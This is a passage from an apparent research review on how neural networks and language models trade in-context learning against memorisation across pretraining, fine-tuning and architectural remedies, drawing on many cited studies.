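Nguyen and Reddy's theory also suggests a sharp change when labels become perfectly stable. If labels ever change, the MLP cannot always be right, so c₁ stays above zero, the integral grows without limit, and ICL should always form given enough training. Memory can remove all the error, and so prevent ICL, only if labels are permanent.

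Bryan Chan and colleagues show that the source of errors also matters. Suppose each item has a usual label, but a different one appears with probability p. If the label in the prompt and the correct answer always change together, copying is always right and memory is wrong with probability p. If they change independently and there are only two labels, memory is still wrong with probability p, but copying is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, memory is wrong 10 per cent of the time and copying 18 per cent. The same amount of randomness in the labels can therefore favour either strategy.

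The clearest disagreement is about when ICL first appears. If the two circuits are independent, memorising can only delay copying, so ICL should appear soonest when labels change at every step. The opposite happened in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, which kept guessing for a long time when trained on changing labels.

The difference between the two designs may explain the conflict. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label into a single token, so one attention step can find the match and read its label. Singh and colleagues used separate tokens, which require two layers to work together, and memorising helped to build the second layer. An experiment could test this explanation by training both designs on the same items with accurate prompts, varying only how long each item keeps its label, and recording when ICL appears. If more stable labels made ICL appear earlier only with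 separate tokens, the likely reason would be that memorisation and ICL share parts of the network. If they delayed ICL in both designs, the results would favour the account based on independent circuits.

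## Does the same trade appear when language models are pretrained on text?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers can't control how often the facts in ordinary text change, or how reliably a passage reveals them. So they have disrupted particular patterns in real text, trained small language models on invented documents, and tested copies of larger models that developers saved during pretraining.

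### Patterns that recur within a passage

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on real text. They looked for parallel structures, pairs of phrases in one passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and a later "infant mortality in 2013". Each pair resembles two worked examples of the same small task.

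To find such pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of a later phrase:

$$S=\log p(x\mid c;w')-\log p(x\mid c;w)$$

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text just before it, and w and w′ are the weights before and after the training step. The researchers replaced x with a random token in the pairs with the highest S, then continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text.

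In tests of in-context learning (ICL) on nine simple tasks, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt, the models' accuracy above chance was on average 51.1 per cent lower than that of models trained on clean text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random lowered it by only 1.5 per cent. After fine-tuning on the tasks, both sets of models did about equally well. The models had therefore lost some ability to learn from a prompt but kept the skills that the tasks required.

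Exact repetition explains only part of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers left repeated phrases intact and damaged only the looser pairs, accuracy still fell by 37.9 per cent.

Replacing predictable tokens with random ones removed the patterns, but it also taught the model that its context is misleading. In Ku and colleagues' terms, it lowered cue reliability. Chen and colleagues chose this method because GPT-2 could already learn in context and they lacked the resources to train new models from scratch. The experiment shows that misleading patterns can make a model unlearn ICL. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would acquire ICL if it never saw parallel structures.

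Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, later tried adding helpful patterns instead. They continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a billion tokens that included real passages in which a term is defined and then used. This didn't help the model apply definitions from a prompt to new combinations, but training on synthetic documents that defined word endings and then required the model to produce them did. A billion tokens is little for pretraining, so real passages may still have an effect with longer training.

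### A slightly unreliable context favours memory

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, controlled the text completely by training an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a fixed birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. They tested whether the model could recall these facts unaided, whether it could read facts about unfamiliar people from its prompt, and whether it followed the prompt or its training when the two conflicted. The third test serves the same purpose as swapping labels in Omniglot.

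When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from its context. It learned to do both when documents contained two differently worded paragraphs about each person, and it learned to read from context first. When a prompt then contradicted the facts stored in its weights, the model consistently followed the prompt, even though it could recall those facts with near certainty.

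This seems to contradict the idea that predictable data favour memory, because these facts never changed. The model began to prefer its stored facts only when the researchers introduced errors into 1 per cent of the facts in the first paragraph about a person and left the second paragraph correct. Even then, it followed the prompt early in training and switched to its stored facts as it learned them.

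The two kinds of predictability explain this result. A person's birth city is still the same in nearly every document, so stability remains high, but the first paragraph no longer perfectly predicts the second. The errors make the data less predictable overall, yet they favour memory, because copying from the first paragraph is now wrong 1 per cent of the time and recalling the stored fact avoids those errors. Similarly, Ku and colleagues' transformers continued to rely strongly on context only when their prompts were always correct.

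A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why so few errors are enough. There are 200 possible cities. Suppose a model gives the city in the first paragraph a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Its average training loss on the second mention is

$$-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{199}\approx 0.11$$

A model that recalls the right city with probability 0.997, about the level Kim and colleagues measured, has a loss of 0.003. The loss from copying is more than 30 times as large, because it is very high in the few cases where the copied city is wrong.

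The model then lost much of its ability to use the context. The table shows how accurately it read facts about unfamiliar people at the end of training.

| Facts changed in the first paragraph | All people equally common | Zipfian frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The first column shows something close to replacement in the strong sense, in a model trained on sentences instead of labelled drawings. The model's attention also shifted away from the context and towards the person's name, even for people who were not in its training data.

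A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 prevented most of this loss at the lowest error rate. The model came to rely on memory for the most common 5 per cent of people and continued to follow the prompt for the rarest 5 per cent. But when the data were skewed and had no errors, the model followed the prompt almost regardless of how well it had learned a fact. Kim and colleagues conclude that models balance memory and the prompt only when the training data combine repetition within documents, a few inconsistencies, and a skewed distribution.

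The balance might not last with more training. If each training sequence held one document, the rarest person would appear in about 11 documents during the run and the most common in about 540,000. A much longer run could repeat the rare people often enough for the model to memorise them too.

### Useful context can keep facts out of the weights

The trade also seems to work in the other direction. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. They varied only the context window (the number of tokens a model can process at once), from 512 to 32,768 tokens. On knowledge questions without supporting text, the models did best with a window of about 2,048 tokens and got worse with longer ones.

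Their explanation is that a model doesn't need to store a fact if it can look the fact up earlier in the book. They prove that the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given error never increases as the context gets longer, since a model with a longer context can always ignore the extra text and do what a model with a shorter context does. This shows that a model could store less, but it doesn't show that training will make it do so.

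The decline could also come from a lack of practice with short inputs like the test questions. When the training window is 512 tokens, every prediction has fewer than 512 tokens before it, but only 1.6 per cent do when the window is 32,768. Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that the best window depends on the length of the test questions. They also trained models on long sequences while blocking distant context, and the decline disappeared. But blocking distant context restores both practice with short contexts and the need to store facts, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

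### Preferences change in real pretraining runs

Kim and colleagues repeated their tests on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many points in pretraining. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the pattern was similar to the one in the invented biographies. When the prompt contradicted a known fact, the models at first tended to follow the prompt, and this preference weakened as training continued. At the end of pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter model gave the stored answer 86.8 per cent of the time and the prompt's answer 5.3 per cent. OLMo-7B, a model from another developer, was more divided, at 55.1 and 38.9 per cent. (Instruction tuning, a later stage of training, can reverse these preferences.)

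The largest Pythia model could still read facts about unfamiliar things from its prompt throughout pretraining, so this is replacement only in the weaker sense. The larger models shifted further towards stored facts, probably because they learned those facts faster and more reliably. These results fit the account based on errors and skewed frequencies, but they don't show that either caused the shift, because nobody altered Pythia's training text.

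*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) followed several kinds of ICL through the same Pythia checkpoints. The simplest task was to continue a sequence of random tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt, which a model can't do from knowledge stored in its weights. This ability appeared suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run. At the end of the run, every model with at least 410 million parameters did the task with at least 93 per cent accuracy. The ability to translate single words from examples improved gradually until much later in the run.

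In a third task, the prompt conflicted with stored facts. The model had to suppose that two countries had switched capitals and, given the new capital of one, name the new capital of the other. Performance fluctuated throughout training, but this may not be entirely because of competition from memory, since the model also had to work out an answer that the prompt never stated.

Models copied rare tokens less accurately than common ones. The gap narrowed early in training, then stayed about the same from roughly step 20,000. A plausible explanation is that models learn less precise vectors for rare tokens, which makes it harder to recognise a match. This result is compatible with the small-scale finding that rare items favour ICL, because those experiments tested whether memory could take over from copying, and memory doesn't help with a random sequence.

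In very small models, ordinary pretraining can also displace a rule that uses the prompt. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and gave it openings such as "Sue cried because". By step 925, it preferred "she" to "he" in 94 per cent of such cases. By about step 3,500, it almost never did, although the distribution of the training data hadn't changed and the reversal wasn't visible in the training loss. The model still chose "he" correctly after a boy's name. The general preference for "he" in web text had overridden the cue from the name.

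This isn't strictly ICL, because the link between Sue and "she" is itself stored in the weights, but a default answer did replace one that depended on the prompt. The rule survived when the researchers trained the model on simple children's stories, in which "she" follows female names much more often than in the web text. Replacing every supporting "she" in those stories with "he" eliminated the rule. Adding supporting examples to the web text never produced a recovery that passed their checks.

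The same rise and fall appeared in the smallest Pythia models but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Larger models therefore kept using the prompt in this way, whereas in Kim and colleagues' tests, larger models relied more on stored facts. Both effects could arise because larger models learn more specific associations. They can learn what usually follows "Sue" as well as which pronoun is more common overall, and they store more facts that a prompt might contradict.

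### Trillions of tokens without a lasting decline

The small networks that lost ICL in 2023 had trained for far longer than usual, so the most relevant language models are those trained on very large amounts of text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints from two such families, OLMo3 and Apertus, which trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a common rule recommends for their size.

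Wen and colleagues reversed the labels in eight classification datasets, so that examples in the prompt marked positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. To answer correctly, a model has to learn the reversed labels from the examples instead of relying on their usual meanings. The models switched back and forth between these two behaviours over trillions of tokens. If ICL were transient here, accuracy on the reversed labels would have risen and then fallen for good. Accuracy with ordinary labels stayed steady. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual meanings, while large ones often followed the examples.

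The switches could be sudden. In another test, the prompt contained subtraction and addition problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, got 81 per cent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The tempting wrong answer here, the next number in the sequence, comes from the prompt and not from memory. A model that fails to learn a task from examples may therefore be using the context in a cruder way, rather than having replaced ICL with stored answers.

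Wen and colleagues showed that a single training step hardly changes these behaviours, and that averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduces the swings without removing them. They suggest that different circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data influence which circuits dominate. In a preliminary experiment, they continued to train OLMo3-32B on text chosen to favour one behaviour or the other, and the model then showed the intended behaviour more consistently. The original training text was in random order, so the swings can't be explained by data becoming more predictable during training.

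How much a checkpoint relies on memory varies by task. Across checkpoints, the correlation between results on two similar film-review datasets was only 0.43. Testing a model on one reversed task could therefore give a misleading picture of how much it relies on memory overall.

Nobody seems to have found a large language model that acquired a general ability to learn in context and then lost it permanently during pretraining. Some forms of in-context learning (ICL) are still improving late in pretraining. Yang and colleagues gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words and show three of the four possible combinations, and the model has to supply the fourth. The endings change in every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them. For example, if "or" means big, "um" means one and "nak" means many, then many big wugs are "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example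 answers "wug-or-um".

OLMo-2-7B initially depended more on the nearest example than on the word naming the requested number. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. Its accuracy rose above chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the correct form without a list of options after about 3.6 trillion. Of 16 series of checkpoints from different models, four ended clearly above chance, one was borderline and 11 fell short. Most of these models never developed the ability, rather than developing it and then losing it.

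*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in the same model. The model could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 42 billion tokens. By 630 billion tokens it could also find a label by an item's category, and it could still do so at 3.9 trillion. The test showed no sign of a decline, though it used only 30 prompts of each type.

Theories from small networks suggest why ICL might last in language models. New names, invented terms and private details appear constantly in text, so predicting a large share of it always requires the context, which keeps training the model to copy. Training for many rounds on a small, closed collection of documents would be a harsher test of whether ICL lasts.

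### Can examples correct a rule that hardly ever changes?

Arithmetic is among the most stable material in text, because the plus sign almost always means addition. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples in a prompt can override ordinary arithmetic. It altered arithmetic in nine ways, for instance by exchanging the meanings of the operators, reversing the digits of every number, or adding a constant to every result. The models had to infer the new rule from up to 512 worked examples.

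With 512 examples, the open model Qwen2.5 72B answered 51.3 per cent of the questions correctly. About a fifth of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, and without them the model's score fell to 44.1 per cent. GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.7 per cent on the full set.

These scores alone don't show that memory is the obstacle, since the new rules could simply be hard to infer. To check, O'Brien and colleagues compared exchanged operators with arbitrary letters used in place of operators, such as "5 A 4" for "5 + 4". The table gives accuracy for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

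| Parameters | Exchanged operators, 8 examples | Letters, 8 examples | Exchanged operators, 512 examples | Letters, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16.5% | 57.8% | 19.5% | 77.3% |
| 14 billion | 20.8% | 88.4% | 44.9% | 98.7% |
| 32 billion | 29.3% | 87.1% | 52.5% | 99.6% |
| 72 billion | 28.8% | 96.4% | 44.5% | 99.6% |

The largest model learned what the letters meant almost perfectly from eight examples. When the symbols already had a meaning, its accuracy was less than half as high, even with 512 examples. This is strong evidence that the models can still learn new meanings from context, but that familiar meanings interfere.

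The models did use the examples to some extent. With 64 examples that followed no consistent rule, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer to 44.5 per cent of questions, compared with 14.5 per cent when the rule was consistent. Both figures exclude questions for which ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer. The largest Qwen model scored 24.9 per cent on reversed digits when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples, and 85.3 per cent when the prompt also explained the rule.

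We can't tell from the benchmark whether stability itself causes the interference, because arithmetic is both stable and extremely common in text. The models had also gone through further training after pretraining. An experiment closer to those of Ku and colleagues would compare facts that text mentions equally often but that change at different rates, such as a country's capital and its head of government. If stability itself matters, a model should be more likely to accept a correction about the head of government than about the capital.

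### Testing models in unfamiliar environments

If heavy training on predictable text destroyed ICL, the most heavily trained models should struggle in situations that their training didn't cover. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts models in environments that are meant to be new to them. General skills from training surely help, but a model still has to work out the rules of each environment from what it observes there. A high score would be good evidence that a heavily trained model can still learn from its context.

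Performance on ARC-AGI-3 would reveal little about whether a model relies on in-context learning or stored solutions when both are available, because the model has no stored solution for a new environment. The Omniglot test on characters held out of training has the same limitation. To find out, researchers would have to take environments that a model had practised many times, change one of the rules, and see how soon the model stopped acting on the old one.

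## Does fine-tuning make a language model rely less on its context?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They use instruction tuning to build an assistant, with examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Researchers can easily change these examples and compare the model before and after fine-tuning, which is rarely possible with pretraining.

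As in the Omniglot task, a model can often produce the right response in two ways. If an example gives an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for, the model can read the answer in the passage or recall it from pretraining. A model that comes to prefer recall might still be able to learn an unfamiliar task from worked examples. Most studies of fine-tuning don't test this separate ability, only whether a model follows facts in its prompt.

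### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, instruction-tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three common datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 steps, they tested the models on prompts that contradict stored knowledge. In one passage, Afghanistan moved its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the model has to name the capital. Other prompts contain biographies of 500 real people with details changed. In a third set, the model has to give a famous saying an unusual ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

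During fine-tuning on TULU, Llama2-7B's reliance on context across these tests rose from 30 to 60 per cent, then fell to about 35 per cent. On the passages about world facts alone, it rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent before falling. The same pattern appeared across the other models and datasets, and telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent it. Reliance often peaked well before the model had seen all the training examples once.

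Scores on standard tests of mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge and reading kept improving long after reliance on context had peaked. Even the reading test could not detect the decline, because its passages agree with the facts. By the end of fine-tuning, Llama2-7B still followed the context slightly more than it had before, so it had lost most of what it gained earlier in fine-tuning.

### Examples that don't need their passage

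Fine-tuning made the model more inclined to use its memory in general, even for facts that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5 per cent of Alpaca, and tested the model on false statements about capitals. Its reliance on context still rose and then fell, so memorising facts that later compete with the prompt does not explain the fall.

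Next they kept only the examples that included context, about 30 per cent of Alpaca. The decline remained, and it also appeared when they trained on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

The decline in reliance on context depended on whether the model needed the passage. The researchers measured how well the pretrained model could predict each response without the passage, then discarded the quarter of examples it predicted best. When the model was fine-tuned on the rest, its reliance on context barely fell with Alpaca and didn't fall with SQuAD. The smaller dataset is unlikely to be the reason, since reliance had still fallen after a much larger cut to Alpaca.

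Some of the redundant examples are hard to spot. Suppose a prompt names a country and asks for its top five goalscorers. During training, the model predicts each word of the response given the correct words before it. After the first player's name, it can infer the country and recall the other four without using the prompt.

This is good evidence that predictable answers can make a large language model rely less on its context, though "predictable" here means that the model already knows the answers. Goyal and colleagues did not test environmental stability, because they did not vary how long an answer stays correct.

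### Why the decline comes later

To explain the delay, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one attention layer. A prompt consists of a context word c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores for the possible answers are

$$z=\sigma_c\,v(c)+\sigma_s\,v(s)+\sigma_r\,v(r)$$

where each σ is the share of attention that a word receives and each v is the support that the word gives to the possible answers. If the model already knows the capital of Thailand, v(s) supports "Bangkok" even without the context.

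The training data mix examples that need the context with examples that don't. At first, the model does badly on those that need it, and their large errors push attention towards c. Once the model can answer them, their errors shrink and the examples that don't need the context have more influence. For these, the stored association supports the answer more strongly than the context does, so the model can become more confident by moving attention back to s.

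A simple calculation, not from the paper, shows how the balance can change. With the usual training loss, the push to raise the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If p is 0.1 for an example that needs the context and 0.9 for one whose context is redundant, the push from the first is nine times as strong. If p for the first example then rises to 0.99 while the other stays at 0.9, the push from the first is only a tenth as strong as the push from the other.

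The proof covers the first two training steps, for a suitable learning rate, when training changes only the model's attention. It therefore shows that such a reversal can happen, but not that it must happen in a 7-billion-parameter model. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell, but the researchers don't treat this as proof of the cause, because information from the context also spreads to other positions.

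None of the remedies they tried worked without a cost:

- Discarding redundant examples preserved reliance on context but lowered scores on standard tests. It also requires a dataset that stores passages separately from questions.
- Adding prompts with false facts, equal to 10 per cent of Alpaca, helped with altered biographies but not with famous sayings. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 per cent. Adding 1 per cent to TULU made little difference.
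- Training only the query and key matrices, which control attention, helped with false world facts but not with biographies or sayings. It could also lower scores on standard tests.

### When ignoring the context is sensible

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models followed false context much less than their pretrained versions did when the prompt merely replaced one fact with another. The difference nearly vanished when a coherent passage presented the same false fact. The paper interprets the change as greater scepticism towards unsupported claims, rather than a general distrust of context.

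In other comparisons from 2026, instruction tuning mostly weakened the influence of context. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), pretrained models generally followed contradictory statements at least as often as tuned ones. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the prompt 18.1 per cent more. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, within model families, instruction tuning reduced the harm added context did to factual accuracy by 40 to 70 per cent. The paper treats this as an improvement, whereas Goyal and colleagues would count less reliance on a false passage as a failure.

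Scepticism does not explain all of Goyal and colleagues' results well. Many of their false passages were coherent, yet the model still came to rely on them less. A request to end a saying with "heavy" also contains no claim for the model to doubt.

### Memorising where eight people live

In a much smaller experiment, Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. Four used real names and cities, and four used random strings. None of the training prompts contained the answer, so the model had to memorise it. It learned all the real pairs and two of the invented ones.

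The researchers then stated in the prompt that each person lived in "Kjheergg", another invented city, and asked the question again. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. Afterwards, it did so four times, gave a memorised city twice, and gave a garbled string, such as "Kxxh", twice.

The model still followed the prompt for both people whose cities it had failed to memorise. For the six whose cities it had memorised, it gave the stored answer for two, the prompt's answer for two and a garbled string for two. This fits the researchers' theory that a model relies on whichever source is more accurate for a particular input. But the garbled answers suggest that fine-tuning also made the model worse at copying an unfamiliar string. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the model almost always followed it.

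The experiment shows that a memorised fact can override a contradictory statement in the context, but eight prompts are too few to estimate how often this would happen. It is also a harsher test than ordinary instruction tuning would be, because copying from the context never helped during training.

### Does the chat format hide the ability?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. They argue that models learn to pay less attention to text marked as the user's. The markers for the user's text and the assistant's are part of the chat template, a fixed format that instruction tuning usually applies to each conversation.

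In their main test, a model must retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Nothing in the text contradicts the model's stored knowledge, so a failure can't come from a preference for remembered facts. The researchers tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and most made more errors after instruction tuning. Removing the chat template reduced the errors, sometimes to fewer than the pretrained model made. Llama-2-13B-Chat retrieved 92.1 per cent of the keywords with the template and 95.8 per cent without it. The model could still retrieve the text after fine-tuning, but the template made it less likely to do so.

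Wang and colleagues also examined attention heads that retrieve information from the context. With the template, these heads attended less to the user's text and more to the start of the assistant's response. Scaling down attention to everything except the user's text raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score to 93.8 per cent, which recovered a little under half of the difference. However, it slightly reduced accuracy on a reading test that also requires arithmetic. Weaker attention to the user's text is therefore probably only part of the cause.

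The two explanations overlap, because both groups trace the problem to training responses that the model can produce without relying much on the prompt. Wang and colleagues classed only 10 to 23 per cent of the instructions in three common datasets as depending strongly on the user's text. The groups differ on whether the model learns from such data a general preference for its memory or a habit tied to the chat format.

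Goyal and colleagues applied a chat template whenever they tested their models, so the chat format may have contributed to the decline they saw. Repeating their tests without the template at each stage of training would help separate this explanation from the others. If the decline disappeared, the chat format would be the main cause.

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues added a special token to the training instructions that depended most on the user's text, then added the same token to every test prompt. Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but by at most 2.9 percentage points. For Llama-2-7B trained on the ShareGPT dataset, retrieval of the hidden sentence improved from 34 to 70 per cent, but the rating of the model's general responses fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

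### Training with useful context has the opposite effect

If training with redundant passages leads a model to rely on its memory, training with useful passages should lead it to rely on its context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three models on about 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages and one without. The table gives their accuracy when the test prompts contained passages. The last two columns cover a test whose passages contradict known facts.

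| Model | 11 tests, trained without passages | 11 tests, trained with passages | Conflict test, trained without passages | Conflict test, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Training with passages raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average and by about 15 points on the conflict test. The version of Llama 3.1 trained with passages attended most to the passage for 60.6 per cent of the words it produced, compared with 23.6 per cent for the other version. But the models trained with passages did worse on questions that came without a passage.

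Lee and colleagues also trained models on false facts to test whether training with passages makes a model store less in its weights. Models that saw the questions and false answers along with passages containing those answers memorised them less, and kept more of their original knowledge, than models that saw only the questions and answers. This is better evidence of reduced storage than a low score without passages, which might only mean that the model is not used to answering questions without them.

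These results may be consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that reliance on context declined even when every SQuAD example had a passage. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, while Goyal and colleagues followed one model over time. A model trained with passages could rely on context less than it did at its peak, but still more than a model trained without them. Goyal and colleagues' theory also predicts that adding questions without passages pushes attention further towards the subject.

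Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled the usefulness of the context more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, of which zero, four or eight came from the same field as the question. Training with more relevant documents raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when the test prompt had no documents or its documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction". The amount of text can't explain the effect, because the number of training documents per prompt never changed.

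However, the test questions were new to the models, so a lower score without documents doesn't show that a model failed to memorise particular answers. The model may have become worse at using information already stored in its weights.

Relevant documents shifted the training signal away from the fact-storing MLPs and towards attention. In smaller Qwen3 models, training only the MLPs gave better results without documents and more resistance to misleading ones. Training only attention, also in these smaller models, gave better results with helpful documents but made misleading ones more harmful. These results support a causal link between changes to attention and reliance on context.

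Training a model to use its context can also have side effects. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open assistant, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. Its answers became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9 per cent, and shorter answers didn't fully explain the drop. Lee and colleagues found no such loss on seven general language tests, but those tests don't measure how well a model follows open-ended requests.

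### Following a fact and learning a task

Nearly all of this evidence is about facts. Goyal and colleagues, Bryan Chan and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues measured whether a model uses information stated in its prompt, as did Uzunoglu and colleagues in their fine-tuning tests. Wang and colleagues measured retrieval and reading. None of these results shows whether fine-tuning makes a model worse at inferring a new rule from worked examples.

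Instruction tuning may weaken one kind of in-context learning and strengthen another. *TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring the effects of fine-tuning, cites a 2023 finding that instruction tuning made models worse at replacing known associations with new ones from the prompt, but better at learning other relations between inputs and outputs. A tuned model could therefore be more likely to keep the usual meaning of "positive" when the prompt changes it, yet learn an unfamiliar classification more quickly.

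Uzunoglu and colleagues tested rules in a separate experiment, using models with 0.3 million to 7.5 million parameters trained from scratch. Each prompt contained worked examples of a simple operation. For operations on bits and strings, models that saw more examples per prompt in training became more vulnerable to examples of a wrong rule. For single-digit arithmetic, the number of examples made no difference. The researchers suggest that models learn to depend on examples only when using them is easier than storing the rule. When the examples were wrong, accuracy on bits and strings fell towards chance. The models had therefore stopped applying the trained rule reliably, but this alone doesn't show that they had learned the wrong one.

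Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to learn tasks from examples in its context. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analysed a simplified transformer, without softmax, that is fine-tuned to do one task without examples. Training all the attention weights could make the model worse at learning other tasks from examples. Training only the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, improved the target task and preserved the ability to learn others from examples. Including worked examples in the training helped mainly with the target task and weakened in-context learning on others. Experiments on synthetic and real data agreed with these predictions.

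This advice is the reverse of Goyal and colleagues' third remedy, which trained the query and key matrices and froze the value matrices. Following a passage and learning new tasks from examples may require different changes. Freezing the value matrices may help a model follow a passage, because these matrices can store new facts that compete with it. Query and key matrices control how a model compares the examples in its prompt, so freezing them may help it keep learning new tasks.

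Changing the prompt can restore some of the in-context learning that fine-tuning seemed to remove. *TuCo* describes work in which models recovered some of this ability when researchers translated prompts into languages that the fine-tuning data probably didn't cover. Removing the chat template had a similar effect.

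## Can a model be trained to keep both abilities?

Ideally, a language model would store common, stable facts in its weights and use its prompt for anything rare, new or recently changed. Small networks trained in the ordinary way rarely do both for long. Most lost in-context learning (ICL) as they memorised, and those that kept it under an L2 penalty on large weights memorised little. Researchers have since tried changing how a network learns its vocabulary, which examples it trains with, and how its layers are arranged.

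### Learning from words the model has never seen

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness that most tests of ICL miss. An otherwise capable model may be unable even to repeat a token on request if that token was very rare in training. A language model represents each token with a stored vector called an embedding, and a very rare token's embedding stays close to its random initial values.

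Anand and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of ICL. A model has structural ICL if it can still do a task after they replace a token's embedding with a random vector. The vector carries no information about the word, so the model has to rely on the word's place in the prompt. In the same way, a reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell from its position that "gluck" is a noun. A model has conditional ICL if it can do the same task with ordinary embeddings, and it can have this without structural ICL.

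Structural ICL vanished early in the pretraining of real language models. The researchers first studied the MultiBERTs, masked language models that fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. They trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal vectors, then applied it to sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy". Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fell to chance. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly represented "happy" as an adjective, even though it was in a noun's position.

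The researchers found a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token. The model had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and they compared its scores for Z and Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. With a random embedding for X, accuracy rose early and then fell below 50 per cent.

A score below chance means the model favoured the wrong answer, Y. But Y also followed "X are" in the first sentence, so a model that matched and copied text would choose it too. Part of the decline may therefore come from copying from the prompt rather than from stored knowledge. Pythia models of this size could still copy random sequences of ordinary tokens at the end of pretraining, so they had not lost ICL in general.

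To study the causes, Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer masked model on 10,000 invented nouns and adjectives. The model had to identify a word's class, either from a short sentence or from memory, and then repeat words in an order that depended on the class. Ten per cent of the words could belong to either class, so a model relying on memory alone could reach at most 95 per cent accuracy.

When no word was ambiguous, the network never learned to use the context. With 1 per cent ambiguous words it memorised nearly all the others, and with 50 per cent it used the context for all of them. This is further evidence that predictable data encourage memorisation. But structural ICL vanished even when half the words were ambiguous, so making the data less predictable did not preserve the network's ability to handle new words.

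As structural ICL disappeared, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from their random starting vectors. This suggests that the model lost the ability because its later layers no longer received inputs resembling random embeddings.

### Resetting the vocabulary during training

If the later layers lose structural ICL because embeddings become informative, one remedy is to keep erasing the embeddings. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, developed this method to help models adapt to new languages. It works as follows:

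1. Train the whole network for k steps.
2. Replace every embedding with a new random vector and leave all other weights unchanged.
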